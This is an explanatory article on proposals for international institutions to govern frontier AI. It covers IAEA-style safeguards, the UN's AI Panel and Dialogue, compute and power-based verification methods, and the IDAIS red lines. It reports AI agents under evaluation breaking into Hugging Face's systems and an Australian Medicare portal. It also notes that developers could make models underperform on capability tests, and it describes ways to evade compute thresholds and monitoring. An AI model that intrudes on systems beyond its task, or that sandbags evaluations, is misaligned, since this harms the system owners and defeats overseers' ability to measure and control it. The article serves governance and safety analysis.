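# AI safety researchers' proposals for international institutions to govern frontier AI

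## The international agencies used as models, and the UN's own bodies on AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these systems, and people use them nearly everywhere. Since 2023, AI companies, governance scholars and groups of senior scientists have proposed international bodies to oversee them. Most proposals borrow from existing agencies that deal with nuclear energy, aviation, money laundering or climate science. By December 2026, the United Nations had two bodies that study and discuss AI, but no international body had the power to inspect a frontier developer.

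The case for international action starts from the fact that harm from AI crosses borders easily. Someone in one country can use another country's model to write malware that shuts down a hospital in a third. For this reason, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that national regulation may fail to manage the risks of AI even within the regulating country. They also cited estimates that the cost of the compute (computing power) needed to train a model of fixed ability falls by a factor of about ten every two years, which would bring dangerous systems within reach of more actors.

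In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) warns that a local failure of this sort could spread across national borders. Both companies are based in the United States, so this is an extrapolation, but a fairly safe one, because nothing in particular confines an agent on the internet to one country.

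States also fear falling behind. A state that regulates alone slows its own development and stays exposed to whatever its rivals build. Ho and colleagues thought that the geopolitical rewards of AI might discourage states from regulating it properly, and noted that opponents of regulation were already invoking national competitiveness in 2023. Every government might prefer that all of them hold back a little, but none would want to go first. A common standard does not solve this by itself, because each government also needs to know that the others are keeping to it. Researchers have therefore paid attention to verification, meaning methods by which one party checks that another keeps to an agreement.

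Three sets of proposals address these problems. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, published on 22 May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in most domains). That July, Ho and ten co-authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities described four possible institutions. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese, Western and other scientists, produced statements in Beijing in March 2024 and in Venice that September. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao.

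### The International Atomic Energy Agency

President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA to the UN General Assembly in his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953. Under his plan, the nuclear powers would give some of their uranium and other fissile material to an agency that would distribute it for peaceful use. The agency started work in Vienna in 1957 but never became the large stockpile Eisenhower had planned, and it acquired a modest fuel reserve, in Kazakhstan, only in 2019. Instead, it promotes nuclear technology, helping its members with power reactors, radiotherapy and crop breeding, and inspects nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons.

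The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 ties the two tasks together in a bargain. States without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept inspection of all their nuclear material. In return, they keep a right to peaceful nuclear technology. The five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) do not have to accept these inspections, though they voluntarily admit inspectors to some civilian sites. An AI agency that copied this exemption would inspect the states with the most advanced frontier AI less than it inspected others.

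The agency calls its checks "safeguards". They begin with a declaration, in which the state lists its nuclear material and the places that hold it. Each facility then keeps accounts, much as a warehouse does, and at the end of each period the operator takes stock and works out a balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The difference between the recorded and measured amounts is almost never exactly zero, because nobody can measure plutonium in pipes and solutions perfectly. Inspectors ask whether the gap is larger than measurement error can explain. They are concerned with gaps of a "significant quantity", 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is roughly what a first bomb would take. At a large plant, measurement error alone can exceed this amount. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, an error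 of one per cent comes to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. So inspectors also visit, weigh and count items, take samples for laboratory analysis, put seals on containers and leave cameras running until they return.

These checks work best on material that a state has declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme during the years they had been checking its declared material. The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary extra agreement under which a state reports on much more of its nuclear industry and lets inspectors visit more places at short notice. Inspectors can swab surfaces there for traces of uranium or plutonium.

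When inspectors find a breach, the Director General reports it to the agency's 35-state Board of Governors. The Board can tell the state to correct the breach and can withdraw technical help. If the state persists, the Board can recommend that the General Conference, the yearly meeting of all the agency's members, suspend the state's membership privileges by a two-thirds majority. The Board also reports the breach to the UN Security Council. The agency has no further powers, and only the Council can impose sanctions that bind every country. Any of the Council's five permanent members, the same five states that the treaty exempts from compulsory inspection, can veto those sanctions.

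The IAEA is legally an autonomous organisation with its own statute, members, budget and board. It is not one of the UN's specialised agencies, though it is commonly called the UN's nuclear watchdog, as in International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA* (2023). Under a 1957 agreement with the UN, it reports to the General Assembly every year, and to the Security Council when a case touches on peace and security. People who disagree about whether an AI body should belong to the UN can therefore both cite the IAEA.

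North Korea is the IAEA's best-known failure. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but didn't let inspectors in until 1992. It declared about 90 grams of plutonium from a single round of processing, but the agency's analysis of samples pointed to several rounds. In early 1993 the IAEA asked to see two sites that it suspected of holding nuclear waste. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which asked the country to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme from 1994 until 2002, when North Korea expelled the inspectors. It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions days after the test, thirteen years after the Board's first referral.

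Detection worked fairly well in North Korea. Chemists caught a false declaration from a few samples within months of the first inspections, but no one had the power to make the country comply. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six bombs, dismantled them, and then gave inspectors the access and records to confirm that it had done so. Safeguards worked well with a government that wanted others to believe it. It is disputed whether they would also work for AI, which leaves no particles for inspectors to collect.

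### Aviation, money laundering, climate science and physics

The other agencies used as models have narrower jobs. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN specialised agency set up under a 1944 convention, sets safety standards for international flights. It audits each government's aviation authority, which in turn inspects the airlines. Some AI proposals copy this arrangement and call it certification of states. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989 outside the UN system, writes standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Its members assess one another and publish lists of countries with weak controls, which makes foreign banks wary of those countries.

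The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published climate research but does none of its own. It is part of the UN system because the UN's weather and environment bodies created it in 1988. CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, pools its member states' money to run particle accelerators that few of them could afford alone. It has its own treaty from the 1950s and is outside the UN system.

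### The UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue

The UN's own two AI bodies resemble the IPCC much more than the IAEA. The General Assembly set up both in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, which it adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. This carried out a decision in the Global Digital Compact, member states' 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. Resolution 79/325 limits both bodies to non-military AI, which excludes much of what states fear in each other's programmes.

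The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot join. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel, the open call drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries. The Secretary-General recommended 40 names, and in February 2026 the General Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2. States had reached consensus the previous summer, but this time the United States and Paraguay voted against, while China and Russia voted in favour, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026). The members elected Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

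The Panel's task is to synthesise existing research in one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, with shorter briefs when it sees a need. It cannot set rules or enforce standards. The resolution gives it no right to test models or see developers' records, so it depends on published work and whatever companies choose to disclose. The General Assembly gave it no budget of its own, so the Secretary-General has to support it from existing resources, which donors may supplement. The UN neither reviews nor approves the Panel's findings, whereas the IPCC's member governments review its main summaries line by line. This probably helps the Panel publish quickly, but it also means that no government has endorsed its findings.

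By December 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had published a report and two briefs. The central warning of its *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, was that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. The Panel also noted that policymakers need evidence before they act, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. In its brief of 21 September on the Hugging Face incident, the Panel concluded that stopping the agents involved was no assurance that people can reliably keep control of more capable ones, though it declined to predict a severe loss of control. A brief on capacity-building followed in November. The Panel's first comprehensive report should appear in 2027.

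The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting open to every UN member state and to companies, researchers and civil society. It lasts two days at most and alternates between Geneva and New York. It is meant to help governments compare practices and make their national approaches more compatible, and it has no power to regulate or enforce. Delegations from 163 countries came to the first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page.

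Those two days produced a summary by the co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. According to the UN Innovation Network's page *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they saw agreement emerging on four points: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, the protection of human rights and of children in particular, and the need for cooperation, since no government or company can govern AI alone. Few if any governments would object to these points, which don't oblige developers to do anything.

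The co-chairs of the next session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, must hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027. Member states may also decide then whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue in their present form.

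António Guterres, whose term as Secretary-General ends at the end of December 2026, asked member states on 23 November to begin talks on a multilateral framework for managing AI risk. He was speaking at a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wants the framework within a year. It would include shared safety measures and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Neither UN body can provide that oversight under its present mandate.

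### Why capacity-building matters to most members

Capacity-building means helping countries gain the skills, infrastructure and access they need to use and govern AI. Most UN members have no frontier developers to regulate, so a body that only inspected those companies would do little for them directly. Many are also new to the subject; Guterres said in Bridgetown that 111 of the countries at the Geneva Dialogue had never before taken part in any discussion on AI.

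The Panel's November brief, described on the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* page, covers evidence that AI systems perform much worse in many under-represented languages, and that users can get around safety protections more easily in some of them. A model that passes its tests in English may therefore be unsafe in a country whose government cannot test it. Test questions written with native speakers' help would let that government find out. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the Panel also pointed out that a country can adapt an openly available model to local needs or build a narrow system for one task, both of which are cheaper than building a frontier model.

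Lack of money is the obstacle. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, and participants in Bridgetown suggested regional pools of AI chips that several countries would share. The summit's closing document urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more. So far these are only appeals. Under the nuclear bargain, the IAEA can offer a state technical help alongside inspection, whereas the UN's AI bodies have little of their own to offer.

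Some governments want control over AI as much as they want help with it. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said at the summit that small states often have no say in the rules that affect them. When asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a frontier company's models in an emergency, she said it should, and that the switch should be a condition of the sale.

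## The 2023 designs by OpenAI and by Ho and colleagues

### OpenAI's inspection agency

In May 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest companies. OpenAI proposed an agency to oversee projects to build such systems once they passed a threshold of capability or compute. The agency could inspect these projects, require audits, test whether they met safety standards, restrict how widely developers deployed their systems, and set the level of security around them. The IAEA, by contrast, cannot license or close reactors. Altman and his co-authors did not explain who would make an unwilling government obey.

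The agency would find the projects by tracking compute and energy use, which the three thought "could go a long way". They expected companies to begin by voluntarily adopting parts of what an agency might one day require. Individual countries would then implement them, and the international authority would come later. A company that volunteers early bears costs that its rivals avoid, so the voluntary stage was unlikely to last long on its own.

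OpenAI also suggested limiting how fast frontier AI advances. Governments could merge the leading efforts into one project, or everyone could agree to cap the yearly growth in frontier capability, with the new agency backing the agreement. Such a cap needs an agreed measure of capability. The closest existing measure is probably an index by the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a cap might allow seven points a year. Developers would then have a reason to make their models underperform on the tests or to keep their best models unreleased, so the agency would have to test internal models itself.

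The agency would deal only with existential risk, meaning the risk that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its future, and would leave each country to decide matters such as what an AI may say. That was sensible, because the United States and China will not agree on speech. Companies and open-source projects could build anything below the threshold without licences or audits. OpenAI judged the risks of existing systems to be in line with those of other internet technologies, so the exemption covered everything it was selling at the time. It also wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the limits and default behaviour of the most powerful systems, but admitted that it did not yet know how to arrange this.

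One of OpenAI's arguments is hard to reconcile with its proposal for an inspection agency. Altman and his co-authors wrote that superintelligence would be very difficult to stop, because it gets cheaper to build every year and more groups are trying. Stopping it, they said, would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail. But an agency that inspects every project above a threshold must first find every such project, including any that the owners hide. If tracking chips and electricity is enough to find these projects for inspection, it is also enough to find them for a shutdown.

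In OpenAI's defence, a ban gives developers a stronger reason to hide than inspection does, because an inspected developer keeps its product. A permanent ban would also have to hold long after the technology had become cheap. But a ban is easier to check at any site inspectors know about, since they only need to confirm that a data centre is switched off, not work out what it is computing. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, treat complete shutdown as the reliable fallback when monitoring leaves doubt. The surveillance argument is therefore fairly strong against a permanent ban but weak against a pause of a few years. As long as training requires enormous data centres, an agency could enforce either a pause or inspections without watching everybody. If a small group could ever train a superintelligence on ordinary equipment, inspection would require watching everybody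 too.

### Four institutions for eight functions

Before proposing institutions, Ho and colleagues named four objectives: spreading beneficial technology, harmonising regulation, ensuring safe development and use, and managing geopolitical risks such as competition between states. They then listed eight functions an international body might perform. Four concern technology (safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and giving people access to it). The other four concern rules (setting standards, helping countries apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips and models).

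In their mapping of functions to objectives, only monitoring and control of inputs get a plain "yes" for managing geopolitical risk. Setting standards gets a "no", presumably because rivals would not trust each other to comply.

| Institution | Functions | Precedents |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build consensus on opportunities and risks | IPCC; similar panels on biodiversity and the ozone layer |
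| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards and help countries apply them; possibly monitor compliance and control inputs | ICAO, FATF, IAEA |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or acquire frontier AI and give countries access to it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance; the Global Fund against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria; the IAEA's fuel reserve |
| AI Safety Project | Carry out technical safety research | CERN; the ITER fusion project |

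Ho and colleagues doubted that a Commission would have enough science to assess. A recent IPCC report had 234 authors and drew on 14,000 papers, whereas there was little research on the risks of advanced AI in 2023. Without an established body of science, governments might push the findings towards their own interests. Wide membership would make the Commission more legitimate but agreement harder, and Ho and colleagues suspected that smaller, less formal panels might respond faster. The UN's Scientific Panel, co-chaired by Bengio, one of the paper's authors, now does much of the work proposed for the Commission. The United States voted against the panel's membership in February 2026, an early example of the politics they feared.

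The Governance Organization would have trouble keeping up with AI development. International standards take years to negotiate, and Ho and colleagues observed that frontier models from a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. Billions of people use AI every day, so the organisation would also have to decide which systems to leave unregulated, and OpenAI's exemption raises the same difficulty.

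The Collaborative would serve countries that the market neglects. Gavi negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies on behalf of low-income countries, and a Collaborative could similarly bargain over the price of AI or pay for models in neglected languages. It might also use its models defensively, for example to repair security holes in critical infrastructure before dangerous systems spread. Ho and colleagues questioned whether access was the main obstacle for poor countries, which may also lack the infrastructure, training and local businesses to make use of AI. They also worried about misuse, because an attacker could exploit a model's ability to find security holes. Members might therefore have to accept tight restrictions on technology they had helped to pay for.

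The Safety Project would pool researchers, engineers and compute, and get access to models through agreements with the leading developers. Ho and colleagues were unsure whether this would work better than leaving safety researchers in the companies, where they work beside the people who build the systems. Joint appointments might help. Companies might also refuse access, because a visiting researcher could copy a model or learn how to rebuild it. Researchers can avoid this problem when testing a model for misuse, which they can do through its ordinary interface. Studying a model's inner workings requires its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but an older model is often enough.

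Ho and colleagues did not claim that their four-way grouping was the best one, and they left open whether new or existing organisations should take on the roles. Their paper is best read as a set of separate options, so a government could support the Commission without supporting the inspectors.

### How closely to check, and why states would join

The Governance Organization could monitor compliance in ways that range from mild to very intrusive. At the mild end, states or companies report on themselves, as states do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. For example, AI developers could register their large training runs.

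A further step is to certify states, much as ICAO audits aviation authorities. Ho and colleagues also cited FATF and the International Maritime Organization, which check governments' rules and sometimes their enforcement. Under this approach, foreign inspectors don't visit companies, but governments have to police firms that they may regard as national champions. The most intrusive option is for an international body to detect and inspect large data centres itself, somewhat as the IAEA does with nuclear sites. Ho and colleagues expected agreement to get harder as oversight became more intrusive.

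Existing AI rules are mostly mild, even within single countries. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report large training runs, until a new administration revoked it in January 2025. Britain tests models by agreement with their developers. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that authorities in all three places have relied on developers' own figures for compute and have had no independent technical means of checking them.

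Ho and colleagues suggested several reasons why a state might accept more. A shared view of the danger would help, as would money and technical assistance. Members could offer access to AI or compute to states that join, or refuse to import AI from uncertified countries, much as states close their airspace to flights from countries that lack ICAO certification. An import ban would matter to the United States or China only if large markets took part. Many states outside FATF follow its standards because they see an advantage in doing so, which is somewhat encouraging.

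These incentives weaken as the stakes rise. Under an agreement resembling arms control, each state would fear that others were secretly cheating and that inspectors would expose its own secrets. Negotiators struggled over verification for the Chemical Weapons Convention and failed to agree on it for the Biological Weapons Convention. Ho and colleagues hoped that automated monitoring, perhaps by AI, could examine large training runs without exposing a developer's secrets.

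### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Ho (2023), in *Exploring institutions for global AI governance*, warned that AI would be unlike nuclear technology, aviation or particle physics. The plainest difference is that AI models can be copied. A stocktake would reveal if someone took 8 kg of plutonium from a plant, but not if someone copied a model's weights, because the original would still be there. The copy could cross a border over the internet and run wherever there are enough chips. An AI agency would therefore have to do much of its work before and during training, and then make sure that the developer guarded the weights.

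Falling costs are the other difficulty. The IAEA can keep 8 kg of plutonium as its standard for decades because the physics of plutonium does not change, but AI has no such constant. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Under 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

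That is the price of running a model, which is little direct evidence of who can train one. But anyone who gets a copy can soon run it cheaply. Ho and colleagues cited a tenfold fall in training costs every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in four years.

Koopmanschap and Barten explain that two trends undermine a compute threshold. Better algorithms reduce the number of operations that a dangerous capability requires, so a model with that capability can fall below the threshold. Better hardware can perform the same number of operations in a smaller building, which makes a violation easier to hide. Ansari also lists ways developers can work around a threshold, such as distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, and using more compute when a model answers questions instead of when it is trained.

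Regulators have reasons both to raise a compute threshold and to lower it. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, so a fixed threshold soon covers models far behind the frontier. That is a reason to raise it, and Ansari reports a recommendation that the EU move to 10²⁶. But regulators would have to lower the threshold to keep covering a given danger, and a single threshold cannot serve both purposes. A threshold based on capability, which OpenAI also allowed for, avoids this conflict, but nobody can fully measure a model's capabilities until the developer has trained it, and by then its weights could be stolen.

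Capability also spreads through legal channels. The best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less on several benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. If that continues, an agency that inspected only the frontier would give the world roughly a year to prepare for each new capability, unless it also controlled the release of weights. That could be very useful for repairing software, but it is much less than nuclear safeguards are meant to achieve.

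### What inspectors could see

The best reply to these objections is that frontier developers still need things that are hard to make and hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a supply chain that depends on very few companies. The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced logic chips, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory used with them. An agency could track new chips from these factories to data centres.

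The largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt of capacity, and building one that size costs about $38 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Outsiders can also estimate the capacity of some sites in China. A November 2026 report on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page put Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia at 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

Smaller sites are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can find most data centres above 10 megawatts (about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips), because their cooling towers are unusual for buildings of that size. A site with 1,000 chips uses the same sort of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and a hundred chips fit in a shipping container. If the owner conceals the site, even a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice. Public data link 15.7 million of the world's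 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for after further tracing.

A rough calculation shows how this compares with the EU's line. An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in a well-run training job, so

training time = 10²⁵ ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴) seconds

Reaching the EU's threshold would take about 29 days with 10,000 chips and a little under ten months with 1,000. A patient developer could therefore cross it at a site that satellites would probably miss. The argument that satellites can detect training sites is strong for companies at the frontier, whose sites are up to a hundred times larger than the 10-megawatt mark, but weak for developers a few years behind.

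Once inspectors know about a site, they have to find out what its chips are doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) set out six layers of checks in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Three rely on equipment: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors for quantities such as power. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The researchers thought the layers based on people could give some assurance with little preparation, but that cheats could probably get round the technical ones until much more research was done.

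Some of that research has since appeared. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia chip. From five-second recordings of its electricity use, they could distinguish training from inference (running a finished model) and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy.

An inspector might have only one power meter for a whole building. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated this pattern and detected at least 96% of training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate, when the operator did not try to hide them. This supports OpenAI's idea of tracking energy use, though nobody has yet shown that the method works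 on a real data centre.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, came closest to the IAEA's method of checking a declaration. He recorded the current supplied to one chip while it did permitted work, then flagged anything that looked different. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. It can fail without warning if the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is making the original recording. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead describes a way to store a fingerprint of all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The operator must later show that its declared work matches that fingerprint.

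None of these methods will find an undeclared data centre, the gap Iraq exploited before 1991. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) therefore urged governments to start tracking chips now and to make large compute providers report where their data centres are. They also advised against putting AI data centres inside sensitive military facilities, where foreign inspectors would struggle to get in.

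Ansari rated 20 mechanisms by readiness and found that authorities could already use physical inspection and coarse power monitoring. The tools a treaty would need most, such as tamper-resistant meters inside chips and cryptographic proof of what a developer trained, were among the least mature. Ansari cited an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread widely. If work began in 2026, they would be in wide use between about 2031 and 2034, by which time chip production may be less concentrated.

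Even perfect monitoring of compute would not settle the hardest question, which is how dangerous a model is. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors might prove that a training run stayed below a limit, or that a model scored below a set mark on a risk test, without knowing whether the limit or the test captured the danger. IAEA inspectors know what 8 kg of plutonium can do, but an AI agency would have to find out what each new model can do.

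## The IDAIS statements on red lines and how to enforce them

In March 2024, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety drew up a list of red lines, things an AI system must never do or be able to do, whatever the benefit. They then proposed institutions to keep developers from crossing those lines.

### Who meets, and why governments might listen

Four computer scientists founded the dialogues in October 2023: Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. The first meeting took place near Oxford, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Russell argued at the meeting that if developers cannot show that their systems are safe, "they cannot build or deploy" them, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. The next three statements also put the burden of proof on developers.

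The Safe AI Forum runs the meetings with local partners. It began as a project of the research organisation FAR.AI and is now an independent non-profit, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). The Beijing statement's 24 signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. The founder of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance also signed, though Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* (2024) points out that their signatures did not commit either company to any safety measure.

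Nobody at these meetings represents a government. IAPS's *International AI safety dialogues* compares such events to "track II" diplomacy, in which private citizens discuss what officials cannot yet negotiate. Scientists can propose an idea without binding anyone, then discuss it with officials they know at home. Soviet and Western scientists did this from 1957 at the Pugwash conferences, which helped prepare the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

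IDAIS has had some access to government officials, mostly in China. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* reports that the scientists presented the Beijing red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm". *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* reports that Zhang said after the Venice meeting that many governments, including China's, had drawn on the statements when making policy. But he is a founder of the dialogues, and he did not name a particular policy. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that international forums had helped make AI safety a legitimate priority in China, though one that ranked below economic growth. Their examples were the 2023 British summit and a public statement on extinction risk, and did not include IDAIS.

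IDAIS may well have influenced Beijing, but nobody can show how much. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping spoke publicly about preventing loss of control over AI, though a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* doubted that he meant the risk that worries AI safety researchers. There is less evidence that IDAIS influenced Washington. In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would have no part in any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

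### The five Beijing red lines

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five lines, and the signatories expected to add more:

- Autonomous replication or improvement: an AI system must not be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers exact copies and also new systems of similar or greater ability.
- Power seeking: an AI system must not act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
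- Assisting weapon development: an AI system must not "substantially increase the ability of actors to design" nuclear, biological or other weapons of mass destruction, or breach the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons.
- Cyberattacks: an AI system must not be capable of autonomous cyberattacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
- Deception: an AI system must not be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross any of the other four lines.

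Four of the five red lines depend on a word of degree ("unduly", "substantially", "serious" or "consistently"). The five also differ in what a tester would have to look for. The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception concern what a system can do, so a tester could in principle detect a breach before release, but a system crosses the power-seeking line only by acting. For the weapons line, the tester has to know what people could do without the system, which could be measured, for instance, by comparing novices who use it with novices who have only the internet.

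### From national registration to an international body

Under the Beijing plan, each government would register models and training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability. It would then know what advanced AI was in its country and could stop a dangerous model from spreading or running. National regulators would adopt common minimum requirements, and each country would have to pass an international audit of its rules against them to get access to global markets. Ho and colleagues had described this certification of states a year earlier. The auditors would have to check enforcement as well as regulations, since a country can have excellent rules and never apply them.

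The signatories also wanted developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. One of them, Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, asked for at least 10 or 15% in his own remarks that same month, according to Concordia AI.

Six months later, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), agreed in Venice, described the institutions in more detail. An international body would bring together the national authorities responsible for AI safety. It would make sure every state adopted a minimum set of measures: registering models, disclosing information about them and setting tripwires, which are warning signs that trigger an agreed response. Later it might set standards for verification and back them with penalties such as loss of market access. The signatories considered this body only a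 first step. Futurism noted that they did not specify whether it would belong to the UN.

They also proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. A model below the thresholds would need only limited testing. For a model above them, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough to train or deploy. The Venice signatories set a high standard for this case, requiring a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. Yet they also wrote that the science needed to control advanced AI did not exist. Applied strictly, their rule would have stopped every model above a threshold until that science was developed. Regulators would probably accept weaker evidence, but the statement has little guidance on what would be sufficient.

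The last proposal was to create funds for research on AI safety and verification. Many governments and philanthropists would pay into them, so that no single state controlled the results, and the funds would grow to a significant fraction of the world's spending on AI research. Verification research needed the money because many verification tools were still immature in 2026.

### One model, from registration to release

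Suppose a company plans a training run large enough to require registration. Before starting, it tells its national authority how much compute it will use. During training, it tests the model for dangerous abilities. For example, it might have the model attack a replica of a hospital's computer network and count how often the model breaks in without help. Say the early-warning threshold is one success in ten attempts. If the model succeeds once in fifty, the company runs a few more tests and releases it.

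If the model succeeds three times in ten, the company has to write a safety case. The company might argue that identity checks keep out most attackers and that a second AI system blocks requests for hacking, and give a measured failure rate for each safeguard. Auditors with access to the company's staff, systems and records check these claims, and independent experts then approve or reject the case. States have agreed to recognise one another's safety frameworks, so other countries accept the decision and the company does not have to repeat the process in every market.

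Monitoring continues after release. Automated checks test whether the assumptions of the safety case still hold, and shut the model down if someone runs it in a setting the case did not cover. The company reports incidents to a central database. If an incident is severe, the national authorities follow a contingency plan they agreed in advance.

This procedure has two gaps. A company that publishes its model's weights cannot shut down other people's copies, so monitoring does little to prevent harm from open models. And a safety case due at release cannot prevent harm done before then. OpenAI was still evaluating its agents when they broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026. The Venice signatories did suggest that states "could require" experts to approve a safety case before further training. Such a rule might have helped if the safety case had also covered the tests.

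### Whether the lines are precise enough

Two cases from 2026 show how hard the Beijing wording is to apply. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The prime minister said the agent had done little direct damage but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The government did not learn of the breach until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

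The cyberattack line covers systems that are able to carry out attacks resulting in "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". The outcome alone would not show that the agent had crossed it, but an agent that can get into a government health portal may be able to do serious harm in another one. To find out, a regulator would have to test the agent on realistic targets. A company and a government could easily disagree in good faith about this case. The Venice rules on incident reporting would have been much easier to apply, since a delay of about three months is a matter of record.

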